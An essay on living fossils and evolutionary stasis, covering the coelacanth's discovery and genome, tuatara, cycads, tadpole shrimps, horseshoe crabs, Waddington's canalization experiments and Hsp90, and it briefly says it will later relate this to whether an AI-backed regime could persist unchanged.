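# Robustness, evolvability and living fossils: how lineages last without changing, and whether an AI regime could

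## What is a living fossil, and what would it mean for a form not to change?

A living fossil is a surviving species, or group of species, that closely resembles relatives preserved in very old rocks. The usual examples are horseshoe crabs, ginkgo trees, lungfishes and the tuatara, a reptile of New Zealand. Most lineages look very different from their ancestors of a hundred million years ago, but a few do not, or do not seem to. Biologists dispute the term "living fossil", and some want to drop it.

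The most famous living fossil, the coelacanth, turned up in a trawl net in 1938. History Today's *Discovery of a Living Fossil* reports that on 22 December Marjorie Courtenay-Latimer, the curator of the museum in East London, South Africa, got a call about something odd in the catch of Captain Hendrik Goosen, who had been fishing at 40 fathoms (about 73 metres) near the mouth of the Chalumna River. Under a heap of sharks she found a heavily scaled, blue-grey fish about five feet long, with fins like limbs. PBS recounts that a trawlerman with more than thirty years at sea told her he had never seen one like it. She wrote to J.L.B. Smith, who looked after the fish collections of several small museums on that coast. By the time he reached the specimen in February, the museum had stuffed it and thrown away the organs, but he recognised it as a coelacanth, a member of a group that scientists had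 thought extinct for 65 million years, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. He named it *Latimeria chalumnae* in a letter to *Nature* in March 1939.

Smith could identify the fish because its body matched what palaeontologists had described from fossils, "scale by scale, bone by bone, fin by fin", as he wrote in his memoir, quoted by the Natural History Museum. It is unclear how a body could stay so recognisable for so long. It is also unclear how close the match is, since later anatomists have found more differences than Smith's phrase suggests.

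Writers on the long-term future of AI disagree about whether a government that used advanced AI to keep itself in power could last unchanged, as these lineages seem to have done, or would have to change or fall. No such government exists. The last sections take up this dispute.

### How lineages change

An organism's genotype is the hereditary information in its DNA. Its phenotype is the set of traits that develop from that information, such as the shape of its fins or the time of day it feeds. Mutations are changes in the DNA, and they supply new variants. Selection makes a variant more common if its carriers leave more offspring than others, and rarer if they leave fewer. Drift is the random change in how common variants are that occurs because each generation inherits only a sample of its parents' variants. It is stronger in small populations. A variant reaches fixation when it has replaced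 all its rivals, and a lineage's substitution rate is the rate at which DNA changes reach fixation in it.

*Why coelacanths are not ‘living fossils’* (Casane and Laurenti, 2013) explains that a genome could stay unchanged only if mutations stopped, or if selection removed every new variant and drift preserved none. Real populations meet neither condition, so some change in their DNA is certain. How much has occurred, and whether it shows in the body, are open questions.

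A species, by the most common definition, is a set of populations whose members can breed with one another. Nobody can test that on fossils, so palaeontologists separate fossil species by shape, usually the shape of hard parts. This matters for living fossils because specimens of the same shape tend to get the same species name, whether or not they belonged to one breeding population. A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, such as the one that led to the coelacanth in Goosen's net. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, such as all coelacanths, living and extinct.

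### From Darwin's phrase to 853 living fossils

Charles Darwin used the phrase "living fossil" in his letter *To J. D. Hooker*, the botanist, of 24 December 1858. He applied it to the platypus, the lungfish *Lepidosiren*, and the "ganoid" fishes, a group with hard, shiny scales that includes gars and sturgeons. Darwin believed that all of them now lived only in fresh water. He argued that species spread over a large area exist in large numbers, meet the severest competition and so improve the most. In the sea, such species had displaced the old forms, which survived only in rivers and lakes, where the area was smaller and the competition weaker. *On the Origin of Species* repeated the argument a year later. The comparison of its editions at Darwin Online shows that from 1869 Darwin also described the competition in fresh water as "less varied", and for that reason less severe. The book's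 last chapter uses the phrase again, as a name one might "fancifully" give to aberrant species that help us to picture ancient life.

Darwin's idea of a living fossil had little to do with unchanging form. He used the term for the remnants of groups that had lost out to competitors. Elsewhere, without using the term, he noted that the living species of *Lingula*, a burrowing shellfish, differ little from very ancient ones. He did not list coelacanths, and *Why Coelacanths Are Almost “Living Fossils”?* points out that scientists then knew them only as fossils.

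Later biologists took up both ideas and added more. Lidgard and Kitchen (2023), in *Revealing the rise of a living fossil menagerie*, gathered 719 publications from 1860 to 2020 that used the phrase "living fossil", or its equivalent in another language, and gave a reason for using it. The publications contain 1,402 entries and 853 different names. For each entry, they recorded which of eight reasons the original writers gave. An entry can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

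| Reason for the label | What it means | 1860–1950 (273 entries) | 1991–2020 (723 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General similarity | Looks like an ancient relative overall | 35% | 19% |
| Similarity of characters | Particular traits match the ancestral state | 18% | 33% |
| Long duration | Has existed far longer than comparable groups | 29% | 28% |
| Genealogy | Branched off long ago, or sits between distant groups | 15% | 23% |
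| Relic in diversity | Far fewer species now than in the past | 22% | 16% |
| Relic in geography | A far smaller range now than in the past | 16% | 15% |
| Slow evolution | A lower rate of change than in comparable groups | negligible | 7% |
| Fossil first | Science knew the fossil before the living animal or plant | negligible | 6% |

Most people take "living fossil" to mean slow evolution, so it is surprising that even in recent decades only about one entry in fourteen rests on a measured or inferred rate of evolution. The list of names is just as mixed. It includes 114 mammals but only 41 ray-finned fishes, although mammals appear late in the fossil record. It also includes 52 biological molecules, mostly proteins, RNAs and short stretches of DNA, and one line of cultured cells. Some of the growth must come from there being more journals now and better search coverage of recent decades,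 and Lidgard and Kitchen admit that the scoring involved judgement. But the term is used loosely even if the exact numbers are off.

### Whether to keep the word

Casane and Laurenti object less to the term's looseness than to the picture of evolution it implies. They argue that every living species sits at a tip of the tree of life, and none is a surviving piece of the trunk. In their view, calling a species "primitive" or a "living fossil" revives an old picture of nature as a ladder, with some creatures stuck on the lower rungs. They also suspect that the label biases research. They examined twelve recent papers on coelacanth genes, and the four that concluded that the genome evolves slowly had all started from the assumption that the fish is a living fossil. Twelve papers are a small sample, and a team may write such an assumption into its introduction after seeing its results, but the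 pattern counts against the view that the label is harmless.

Other critics object that the term hides evolutionary history. Tadpole shrimps, small crustaceans that live in temporary pools, include living species that closely resemble fossils up to 250 million years old. Yet DNA comparisons in *Toward a Global Phylogeny of the “Living Fossil” Crustacean Order* suggest that the living species originated fairly recently, within the Cenozoic (the last 66 million years). Mathers, Hammond, Jenner and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple global radiations in tadpole shrimps challenge the concept of ‘living fossils’*, warn that a constant shape can conceal the origin and extinction of species. Africa Gómez, who led that study, told The Scientist in *The Falsity of Living Fossils* that she would favour retiring the term. *Disparity of cycad leaves dispels the living fossil metaphor* argues that the metaphor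 has also obscured the diversification of cycads, which are palm-like plants, and recommends judging stasis (little or no net change over geological time) one trait at a time.

Some researchers would rather revise the idea than abandon it. *The Horseshoe Crab of the Genus Limulus* proposes a new word, "stabilomorph", which requires persistence for at least 65 million years. Horseshoe crabs meet this requirement, but *Latimeria* does not. Turner (2019), in *In Defense of Living Fossils*, keeps the old word for groups that combine long stability of form, few living species and a large contribution to the diversity of the evolutionary tree. He does so for conservation reasons, since the extinction of such a group would remove a long branch of the tree.

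Lidgard and Love (2018), in *Rethinking Living Fossils*, think both camps have mistaken what the term is for. They argue that biologists need it to mark something that calls for explanation, not to sort species into two groups. Using the term this way raises a connected set of questions about stasis: what mechanism keeps a particular group of ancestral traits together, why some traits stay the same while others in the same lineage change, how rates of molecular change relate to rates of change in bodies, why some groups that once had many species now have only a few in one corner of their old range, and how much change anyone should have expected in the first place. Each question calls for its own criterion, so the eight reasons need not agree. For Lidgard and Love, whether the coelacanth is a living fossil depends on why someone is asking.

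That is a good answer to the complaint that the term has no definition, since biologists use "gene" and "species" without universally accepted definitions. It is a weaker answer to Beckett Sterner's worry, which Max Dresow relays in a reply to Lidgard and Love on the blog *Extinct*. If one team measures jaws and another measures genes, and each calls its result evidence about a living fossil, nobody can compare the results, and disputes over classification will continue even among people who share a definition. The critics have a strong case against the ladder but a much weaker one against the phenomenon. The cycad study still recommends investigating stasis, and the tadpole shrimp work still leaves a barely changed body plan to explain. The dispute does show that calling a form "unchanged" is meaningless unless one specifies what has not changed.

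### Four things that can stay the same

At least four things could stay the same in a living fossil. The first is its DNA sequence, which changes little when the substitution rate is low. The second is its body form, which can hold steady while the DNA changes, because many mutations have no visible effect. The third is the number of species in its clade, which may stay level because few species arise and few die out, or because many arise and many die out. The fourth is the name of the group, which is the least informative because taxonomists can keep using one name for a long series of different animals. How a name is applied also depends on the available evidence. For example, palaeontologists know fossil ginkgos mainly by their leaves, and the age of the genus, perhaps 170 million years, shifts according to whether they go by leaves, seeds or wood.

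The tuatara's name, number of species, body form and DNA have had different histories. The name has lasted, since the tuatara is the only living member of the Sphenodontia, a clade that goes back to the early Mesozoic. The number of species has collapsed. Sphenodontians lived almost worldwide in the Jurassic, but Dresow gives their present range as thirty-two island sanctuaries off New Zealand's North Island, with fewer than 100,000 animals. Body form has changed slowly, according to a 2017 analysis that found statistically low rates. Such studies rely heavily on the lower jaw, however, and at least one supposedly primitive feature of the skull, a closed bar of bone behind the eye, evolved later. In 2008, researchers announced that the tuatara had the fastest molecular evolution then known in any vertebrate. That record could easily fall once geneticists sample more of the genome, but even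 a middling rate would mean that the DNA, unlike the skeleton, has not changed unusually slowly. The tuatara is therefore a living fossil by its range and its jaw, but not by the 2008 measurement of its DNA.

Different parts of a body can change in different ways. Lidgard and Love illustrate this with a made-up fish lineage in which eye width changes steadily in one direction, tail length wanders at random and pectoral fin length stays the same. A researcher who measured only one of these traits would get the lineage's history wrong. Real fossils show similar differences. Dresow cites a study of 635 traits in 153 lineages. In most of the lineages, different traits followed different patterns, and the more traits the researchers examined, the more likely they were to find a conflict.

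Even for a single trait, "no change" needs a definition, and the usual one is statistical. Let *x* be the average of the trait in a population, such as the mean length of a fin. In the standard model of stasis, *x* at any moment equals a fixed value plus a random deviation with variance *ω*. The expected squared difference between two samples taken at different times is then 2*ω*, whether they are a thousand or ten million years apart. In a random walk, *x* moves by a random step each generation, and the expected squared difference grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A third model is a random walk between fixed limits, where the expected squared difference at first grows as in an ordinary random walk and then levels off.

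None of these models requires a static lineage to evolve slowly. If *ω* is large, the average may vary widely from one century to the next without any net change in the long run. In a 2021 study of skulls that Dresow discusses, Felice and colleagues concluded that modern crocodiles are not in stasis, because they are "rapidly and repeatedly exploring a limited range of phenotypes". Sterner objects that the standard model of stasis can describe this pattern, so the same skulls could support either conclusion.

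### What might hold a form still

If a form does stay within limits, something must keep it there, and three concepts help explain what. Robustness is the persistence of a phenotype when genes or the environment change, and robustness to mutations is called mutational robustness. Canalization is robustness built into development, so that organisms with different genes, or raised in different conditions, reach the same adult form. Evolvability is the capacity to produce heritable variation on which selection can act. Biologists sometimes measure it by the heritable variation a population already contains and sometimes by the range of new forms that mutation could reach, and the two measures need not agree.

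## Have the coelacanth and other living fossils really stayed the same?

The coelacanth's reputation as a living fossil rests on a comparison between one living genus, *Latimeria*, and fossils that are all at least 66 million years old. The oldest fossils come from the early Devonian, and estimates of the group's age range from 410 to 420 million years. In *A Late Devonian coelacanth reconfigures actinistian phylogeny, disparity, and evolutionary dynamics*, Clement, Cloutier and colleagues (2024) put the number of named fossil species at more than 175. In *Giant Mesozoic coelacanths (Osteichthyes, Actinistia) reveal high body size disparity*, Cavin, Piuz and colleagues (2021) count about 63 genera in all, which is few for such a long history.

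Nobody has found a fossil of *Latimeria*, and Cavin, Toriño and colleagues (2021) point out in *The first late cretaceous mawsoniid coelacanth* that nobody has found any coelacanth fossil from the Cenozoic. This may be partly because *Latimeria* lives in deep water, where fossils seldom end up in rocks that people can reach. There are two living species, one off Africa and one in Indonesia, and we cannot tell from fossils how old either one is. So the record consists of a long run of extinct coelacanths, a gap of 66 million years, and then a fish that looks much like them.

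### Coelacanths with unusual bodies

Most fossil coelacanths share a body plan that Smith could recognise in 1938, with fleshy, lobed fins, a three-lobed tail, and a joint across the roof of the skull that lets the front half move against the back. But *Miguashaia*, from the Devonian, had a lopsided tail without the three lobes, and *Allenypterus*, from the next period, the Carboniferous, which ended about 299 million years ago, had a short, deep body.

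The strangest coelacanths lived in what is now Switzerland between 242 and 241 million years ago, in the Triassic. *Early Mesozoic burst of morphological disparity in the slow-evolving coelacanth fish lineage* (Ferrante and Cavin, 2023) describes one of them, *Rieppelia*, a plump fish about 63 centimetres long. Its head, trunk and tail each took up a third of its length, and its gill cover was larger than its whole cheek. The bones of its skull roof had locked together, so the joint across the skull no longer worked. Its close relative *Foreyia* was half the size and had a great bony dome at the back of its head. *Heterochronic evolution explains novel body shape in a Triassic coelacanth from Switzerland*, which first described *Foreyia*, attributes its shape to shifts in the timing of development. This is a conjecture, since nobody can study the embryos. But the fossils do show that coelacanths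 evolved a very different body within a short time at least once.

Size varied even more. Cavin, Piuz and colleagues identified an unlabelled piece of coelacanth braincase in Geneva's natural history museum. Microscopic shells in the surrounding rock helped them trace it to the Jurassic cliffs of Normandy, and they estimate that the animal was five metres long. They scaled up from a complete skeleton of a related fish only 1.6 metres long, so the estimate could be off by a fair amount, but the animal was clearly very large. Two genera of coelacanths reached about this length, which puts them among the ten largest bony fishes that ever lived. After allowing for the number of genera, Cavin and colleagues also found that body size varied much more among coelacanths than among ray-finned fishes, the group that includes most living fish.

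Early coelacanths were varied too. Vanhaesebroucke, Larouche and Cloutier (2025), in *Early sarcopterygian morphological disparity through the Devonian-Carboniferous crisis*, measured disparity, or variety of shapes, using reconstructions of 70 species of early lobe-finned fishes and their first four-legged relatives. They marked corresponding points on each drawing, such as the base of a fin or the corner of a bone, and traced the outlines between them. They then removed differences in position, orientation and size so that they compared only shape. Coelacanths, the standard example of a group that never changes, made up 12 of the 70 species but accounted for about 44% of the disparity in body shape and 48% of that in the cheek. This result depends heavily on one deposit, Bear Gulch in Montana, which preserves fish exceptionally well and supplied most of the species from the early Carboniferous.

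### How much the form has changed

A few odd relatives do not settle whether the main line of coelacanths changed, so Clement and colleagues estimated rates of change. They started from a new fossil, *Ngamugawi wirngarri*, a small fish from Western Australia about 383 million years old, whose skull is intermediate between those of the earliest coelacanths and the later ones. They scored 82 coelacanth species for 322 traits: 268 discrete traits, such as whether a particular bone is present, 14 counts, such as the number of rays in a fin, and 40 continuous measurements of proportions. They then searched for the family trees that best fitted both the traits and the ages of the fossils, which gave them a rate of change for every branch.

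Coelacanths changed fastest in the Devonian and much more slowly afterwards. Since the Cretaceous, their discrete traits, such as whether a part is present or absent, have almost stopped changing. The living coelacanth, *Latimeria*, has accumulated no more of these changes than its relatives had in the Cretaceous. However, the number and proportions of coelacanths' parts have kept changing at about the rate typical of the Mesozoic (252 to 66 million years ago), and *Latimeria* is fairly different in overall body shape from its closest Mesozoic relatives.

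That last finding counts against strict stasis in the coelacanth's proportions, although it comes from only one branch. If a trait only fluctuates around a fixed value, its average rate of change looks lower on a longer branch, because the same small deviation is spread over more time. The branch that leads to *Latimeria* is very long, yet the proportions show no such slowdown.

The missing Cenozoic fossils weaken the result for discrete traits. Ferrante and Cavin (2025), in *A deep dive into the coelacanth phylogeny*, suggest that the apparent decline could come from the lack of fossils, since we would not know about the Triassic burst without a few Swiss sites. They are right about the clade as a whole, because strange coelacanths could have evolved and died out in the last 66 million years without leaving any fossils that we have found. But the gap cannot hide a large net change in *Latimeria*'s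 skeleton, which anatomists can examine directly. The evidence for slow change is therefore better for the surviving lineage than for the clade.

Ferrante and Cavin also checked the data that most studies of the group rely on. They corrected 171 errors in the scores of 37 coelacanths and other fossils, dropped 16 traits and added 18. The resulting family tree was much like the earlier ones, although support for most of its branching points is weak. Clement and colleagues place *Styloichthys*, a fossil from China, at the base of the coelacanth tree, but Ferrante and Cavin exclude it because it lacks a shoulder bone that coelacanths have and keeps an upper jawbone that they lost. If Ferrante and Cavin are right, some of the change at the base of the other team's tree, which affects the Devonian burst, happened outside the group.

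Most comparisons also depend on the parts that fossilise well. Coelacanth gill arches are delicate and rarely survive, so anatomists have reconstructed them mainly from the living coelacanth, *Latimeria*. In *A new Carboniferous coelacanth illuminates the evolution of the actinistian hyobranchial skeleton*, Mondéjar Fernández, Mansuit and colleagues (2026) used X-ray scans to reveal a complete set in a new fossil from Texas, *Aemilia stellata*. They concluded that this part of the skeleton had some evolutionary plasticity. More such findings are likely as scanning improves, because filling in a fossil's missing parts from *Latimeria* makes the two look more alike.

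Clement and colleagues also asked why coelacanths changed faster at some times than at others. They tested five possible influences on each species' rate of change. The best predictor was the rate at which tectonic plates were sinking into the Earth's mantle, a measure of how active the plates were. It accounted for a median of 36% of the explanatory power. The area of flooded continent came next, with 24%, and temperature, carbon dioxide and oxygen mattered little. Clement and colleagues suggest that moving plates created new habitats and separated populations, which then diverged. This is plausible, but the estimates are so uncertain that even the ranking is insecure. Across repeated runs, the share for plate activity ranged from 13% to 60% and the share for flooding from 2% to 46%. The Swiss fishes also fit the pattern poorly, because Ferrante and Cavin think they probably diverged within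 one region of poorly connected lagoons, without a moving plate to separate them.

The 2024 paper concludes that the rates support *Latimeria*'s status as a living fossil, with qualifications. But Richard Cloutier, one of its lead authors, said in Flinders University's *New fossil fish on plate tectonics map* that living coelacanths "might not deserve such an enigmatic title". The paper's conclusion fits the discrete traits, while Cloutier's remark fits the proportions.

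### The argument over the genome

Casane and Laurenti (2013) argued that there was no evidence that the genome or body of *Latimeria* had evolved more slowly than those of other vertebrates. In the same year, Amemiya and colleagues published the genome of the African species and reached the opposite conclusion about its genes. According to Naville, Chalopin and Volff's *Interspecies Insertion Polymorphism Analysis Reveals Recent Activity of Transposable Elements* (2014), Amemiya's team compared 251 genes that carry instructions for making proteins and found that they had changed more slowly in the coelacanth than in lungfish, chickens and mammals, at about half the rate found in four-limbed vertebrates. Nikaido and colleagues, who compared 4,531 genes between the two living species, also inferred a low substitution rate.

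The fish's way of life may explain part of this. *Latimeria* lives for about a hundred years, does not breed until it is about fifty, and carries its young for five years. If its ancestors lived the same way, at most about 1.3 million generations have passed since the end of the Cretaceous. Many mutations arise when cells copy their DNA to make eggs and sperm, so fewer generations should mean fewer mutations per million years. Most changes to a working protein also do harm, and selection removes them.

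Protein-coding genes are only a small part of a genome. Much of the rest is mobile DNA, or transposable elements, which are sequences that can move to new places in the genome, many by copying themselves. They make up between a quarter and a half of the coelacanth's genome. Some writers had proposed that they were nearly inactive in a living fossil. Pallavicini, Canapa and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the transcriptome of the Indonesian coelacanth Latimeria menadoensis*, found repeated sequences, almost all of them mobile elements, in about 11% of the RNA molecules they assembled from the liver and testis. But cells can copy a dead fragment of mobile DNA into RNA along with the gene around it, so this does not prove that the elements still move.

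To look directly for movement of mobile elements, Naville and colleagues compared 5.7 million letters of DNA from the Indonesian species, about 0.2% of the genome, with the matching stretches from the African one. They found 27 elements present in only one species and 3,063 shared by both. The 27 must reflect movement not long before the two species split, or after it. They make up about 0.6% of the sequence compared, while differences between matching letters come to about 1.3%. If the rest of the genome is similar, the two species differ by some 13,000 insertions. That is a rough guess, since the team chose regions with well-studied genes, where mobile elements are somewhat sparser than elsewhere.

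A genome can gain thousands of insertions of mobile DNA while its proteins hardly change. Of the 27 insertions, 21 lay between genes and the other 6 in introns, which are stretches inside a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. None interrupted the part of a gene that specifies a protein. An element that lands there usually breaks the gene, and selection then tends to remove it, while an element that lands elsewhere may do little and persist. Naville and colleagues showed that the coelacanth genome is not inert, but they did not measure whether mobile DNA moves as often in coelacanths as in other vertebrates, so their result does not establish that the genome evolves at a normal speed.

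The rate of change is uncertain because estimates of when the two living species split differ widely. Naville and colleagues cite slightly more than 6 to 8 million years ago, while Cavin and colleagues, in their paper on the Texan fossils, cite 30 to 40 million. The rate per letter per year is *d*/(2*T*), where *d* is the fraction of letters that differ and *T* is the time since the split. The 2 is there because both lineages have been changing. With *d* at 0.013, a split 7 million years ago gives about 0.9 changes per letter per billion years, and a split 35 million years ago gives about 0.19, a fifth as fast.

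The older date looks better on present evidence. The younger one comes from a comparison with humans and chimpanzees, whose genomes differ by about as much as those of the two coelacanth species, adjusted for the faster evolution of primates. Because that estimate assumes coelacanths evolve slowly, it can't be used to test whether they do. *A thirteen-million-year divergence between two lineages of Indonesian coelacanths* also supports an earlier split. It reports that the DNA of a coelacanth caught about 750 kilometres from the known range of the Indonesian species suggests the two Indonesian populations separated about 13 million years ago. If both belong to one branch, that branch must have split from the African species earlier still. An older split would mean that the genome has changed more slowly than the younger date implies, and that some of the 27 insertions could be tens of millions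 of years old.

Casane and Laurenti were right that the coelacanth's genome has kept changing, but the evidence that its protein-coding genes change slowly is now fairly strong. This does not show that slow genetic change kept its body the same. The tuatara's skeleton has changed slowly, yet at least one study found that its DNA changes very fast. Gars also have slowly evolving genes, so whether slow genetic change keeps the body the same is a question for them too.

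### Old groups, young species

Cycads have a reputation for having changed little since the time of the dinosaurs. Nearly all of the roughly 375 living species have a palm-like shape and large compound leaves. *Disparity of cycad leaves dispels the living fossil metaphor* tests that reputation with 45 leaf traits in 109 living and 60 fossil species. The variety of cycad leaves has grown, with some interruptions, since the group's supposed peak in the Jurassic, and is at its highest today. If cycads had been static, it should have stayed level or shrunk. In the best-fitting model, leaves underwent about 0.07 trait changes per million years until the Early Cretaceous, 0.05 from the Late Cretaceous until 23 million years ago, and 0.09 since then. The recent acceleration roughly coincides with the origin of most living species.

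This is good evidence against stasis in leaves. It is weaker evidence about whole plants, because the data leave out stems, cones and leaf size. Cycads seem to have kept roughly the same general build while the details of their leaves changed a good deal.

Tadpole shrimps show the opposite combination, a body that looks the same and a lot of hidden change. *Multiple global radiations in tadpole shrimps challenge the concept of ‘living fossils’* uses seven genes to build a family tree of 38 living species, many of them so alike that only DNA separates them. The two living genera, *Triops* and *Lepidurus*, split about 184 million years ago (plausible range 132 to 259 million). New species began to arise faster about 73 million years ago, and this later expansion produced the species now found around the world. Since fossils show that tadpole shrimps were already widespread by the Early Jurassic,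 many older species must have died out.

The dates also cast doubt on the fossils' names. Palaeontologists have assigned Triassic fossils, more than 201 million years old, to *Triops*, but on the central estimate that genus had not yet separated from *Lepidurus* by then. The uncertainty is large enough that the name may be correct, though the fossils may equally belong to an older relative with the same shape. Quillworts, small water plants of the genus *Isoetes*, also resemble Triassic fossils, yet genetic dating puts the origin of the living species at roughly 45 to 60 million years ago.

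### Crocodilians and the horseshoe crab

Crocodilians can look static because they have kept a familiar general form, but their size has changed a great deal. *Deinosuchus*, a giant crocodilian of Late Cretaceous North America, grew to about ten metres, while living dwarf caimans reach about a metre and a half. Crocodilian skulls have also changed quickly, although Felice and colleagues found that they kept returning to a limited set of shapes.

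*Limulus*, the horseshoe crab of the Atlantic coast of North America, is the best example of a form that has hardly changed. *The Horseshoe Crab of the Genus Limulus*, which proposed the word "stabilomorph", describes fossils from central Poland that are about 148 million years old. It reports no important difference in form between them and young horseshoe crabs of the living species. No other example here shows such a close match over such a long time within one genus.

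But the match covers only the shells of juveniles from one place, and shells do not record physiology, behaviour or DNA. According to the tadpole shrimp study, genetic dating has made the living species of horseshoe crabs look younger than their fossils suggest. Other horseshoe crabs did change, such as *Austrolimulus* from the Triassic of Australia, which had long spines that stuck out far on either side of its body.

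| Group | What stayed much the same | What changed | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelacanths | The basic skeleton, with almost no parts gained or lost since the Cretaceous | Proportions, counts of parts, body size, mobile DNA | No fossils from the last 66 million years |
| Cycads | Palm-like shape and large compound leaves | Details of the leaves, fastest in the last 23 million years; most living species are young | Covers leaves only |
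| Tadpole shrimps | Outward form since the Triassic | Species and their DNA | Fossils are hard to place on the family tree |
| Crocodilians | General form and a limited range of skull shapes | Body size, and skull shape within that range | Biologists disagree on whether this counts as stasis |
| *Limulus* | Shell, for about 148 million years | Little that fossils can show | Covers juvenile shells from one site |

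None of these cases shows a single species surviving for a hundred million years. At most, a genus has persisted, such as *Limulus* or the extinct coelacanth *Mawsonia*, which lasted at least 50 million years. Usually a general body plan persists through a succession of species that differ in size, proportions and DNA. A theory of living fossils therefore has to explain why each new species stayed so close to the body plan of the one before it, when the Swiss coelacanths show that a lineage could leave that plan within a million years or so.

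## What holds a form still, its development or natural selection?

Biologists have explained the persistence of a body plan in two ways. One is canalization, in which development resists change, so few unusual individuals appear for natural selection to act on. The other is that unusual individuals appear all the time and selection removes them. When a new form would leave more offspring, a lineage held still by development should still change slowly, while one held still by selection should be able to change fast.

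### Waddington's fruit flies

In a 1942 paper in *Nature*, the British developmental biologist Conrad Waddington noted that wild animals of one species look much more alike than animals that carry a conspicuous mutation, although the wild ones also differ from one another in many genes. He inferred that selection had shaped normal development to absorb small disturbances, a property he called canalization. He later drew development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. After a light push the ball rolls back to the valley floor, but a hard push can send it over the ridge into another valley.

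Waddington also used the idea to explain how a response to the environment could become hereditary. Ostriches have thick pads of skin where their bodies touch the ground when they squat, and the pads appear in the embryo, before anything has rubbed them. He suggested that rubbing once thickened the skin of the ostrich's ancestors, that selection favoured birds whose skin responded well, and that the pads eventually developed without rubbing. He later named this process genetic assimilation.

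In the early 1950s he tried it on fruit flies. He briefly heated pupae, and some of the adults lacked a crossvein, one of the short veins that link the long veins of the wing. He bred only from these flies, heated their offspring, and repeated this generation after generation, and the share of flies without the vein rose. He also raised some flies of each generation without heat. At first they all had normal wings, but eventually a few lacked the vein, and by breeding from those he obtained lines that lacked it at ordinary temperatures.

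Selecting flies that lose the vein when heated can produce descendants that lose it without heat. Suppose that many genes each add a little to a fly's tendency to lose the vein, and that the vein fails when the total reaches 10. Unheated flies score between 4 and 8, so they all keep the vein. Heat adds 3, so flies that scored 7 or more before heating lose it. Breeding from these flies raises the average score until a few descendants reach 10 without heat. On this account, Waddington's heat treatment revealed existing variants, and his breeding combined them.

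He did something similar with ether vapour, which makes some flies develop something like a second pair of wings in place of the small balancing organs behind their wings. According to *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity in nematode feeding structures*, about twenty generations of selection fixed that trait, so that it appeared without ether. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals* reports that selection favoured particular variants of *Ubx*, a gene that helps determine which body segments carry wings, in a 1996 repeat of the experiment.

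For a long time there was no direct evidence that the variants were present from the start, and some biologists suspected that the stress itself caused new mutations or heritable chemical changes to the DNA. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated the experiment with a different trait, extra wing veins. They used four inbred lines, each with little genetic variety, and a mixed population made by crossing the four. In the mixed population, extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation on. In a second run with stronger selection, almost every heated fly had them within three generations. Only one of the inbred lines assimilated the trait. Another never did, and the other two died out after three generations of heating. The team sequenced the mixed flies and found that many existing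 variants had changed in frequency. The trait seemed to depend on the combined effect of several genes.

These results support Waddington's account of where the variation came from. But Sabarís and colleagues also selected for extra veins in flies they never heated, and the trait spread among them too. Normal development had therefore not hidden all of the variation from selection.

### The protein Hsp90

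Waddington did not know which molecules might canalize development. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist proposed one, Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. They studied fruit flies with one faulty copy of the Hsp90 gene and one working copy. A small share had deformed eyes, wings or legs, and, as *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* recounts, the deformities differed from strain to strain. If the shortage of Hsp90 had simply poisoned development, the deformities should have been much the same in every strain. Rutherford and Lindquist therefore concluded that each strain carried its own hidden genetic variants, whose effects a full supply of Hsp90 suppressed. They could also make the deformities persist in later generations by breeding from deformed flies.

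Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a "capacitor", after the electrical component that stores charge and releases it. Heat and other stresses damage proteins, and the damaged proteins occupy the available Hsp90. Genetic variants that had accumulated unseen would then affect the organism's form just when the environment had changed and a new form might be useful.

The first doubt is how general the buffering is. Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, explain why studies of wild strains can mislead. Selection cannot remove a harmful variant while Hsp90 hides its effect, so such variants may accumulate, but it does remove harmful variants that need Hsp90 to have any effect. Wild populations will therefore hold many hidden variants even if mutation seldom produces them. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues tested this in yeast, using lines that had accumulated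 mutations over many generations under minimal selection. When they impaired Hsp90, variation rose among wild strains, as in the flies, but fell among the mutation lines. Hsp90 apparently exposes the effects of new mutations more often than it hides them, which is a serious problem for the view that it mainly makes organisms robust to mutation.

It is also doubtful whether the hidden variants are useful. In animals, nearly all the traits exposed by impairing Hsp90 are harmful, and later tests found the deformed eyes of Rutherford and Lindquist's flies to be neutral at best. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, report the best counterexample so far, in the red flour beetle. They reduced Hsp90 in male pupae and bred from them. Two generations later, 32 of 757 adults, about 4%, had eyes less than half the normal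 size, a trait never seen before in that population. A drug that blocks Hsp90 produced the same eyes. The trait persisted after Hsp90 had returned to normal, and the team traced it to a single gene, *atonal*. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs had 24.3 offspring on average, and pairs of their normal-eyed siblings had 18.3. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, there was no clear difference.

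So hidden variation can be useful in an animal, at least in a laboratory. It is less clear how often wild animals run short of Hsp90 in an environment where the variation this exposes is useful. Schell and colleagues add that variants that lower Hsp90 occur in some wild fruit flies but are rare and very harmful.

Canalization alone looks like a poor explanation for stasis over millions of years. Waddington's flies and their successors left their usual form within a few dozen generations under strong selection in one direction. Any lineage that lasts a million generations will meet many stresses that expose its hidden variants. Development also leaves much variation visible, such as differences in body size and limb length, which breeders and natural selection can act on at any time.

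### How much change should we expect?

Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, has a simple equation for how fast the average of a trait should move:

change in the average per generation = heritable variance × selection gradient

The heritable variance is the part of a trait's variation that offspring reliably inherit. The selection gradient is the strength of selection, measured by how steeply the number of offspring rises with the trait. If we measure the trait in standard deviations (about two-thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the average), the heritable variance equals the heritability, which is the inherited fraction of all the variation.

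A heritability of 0.4 is ordinary for body measurements. With a selection gradient of 0.1, an individual one standard deviation above the average leaves about 10% more offspring than the average individual. Together they raise the average by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation, which is too little to notice but adds up to 10 standard deviations in 250 generations. In human height, where a standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, that would be 70 centimetres. *Latimeria*'s ancestors may have passed through 1.3 million generations since the end of the Cretaceous, more than five thousand times as many.

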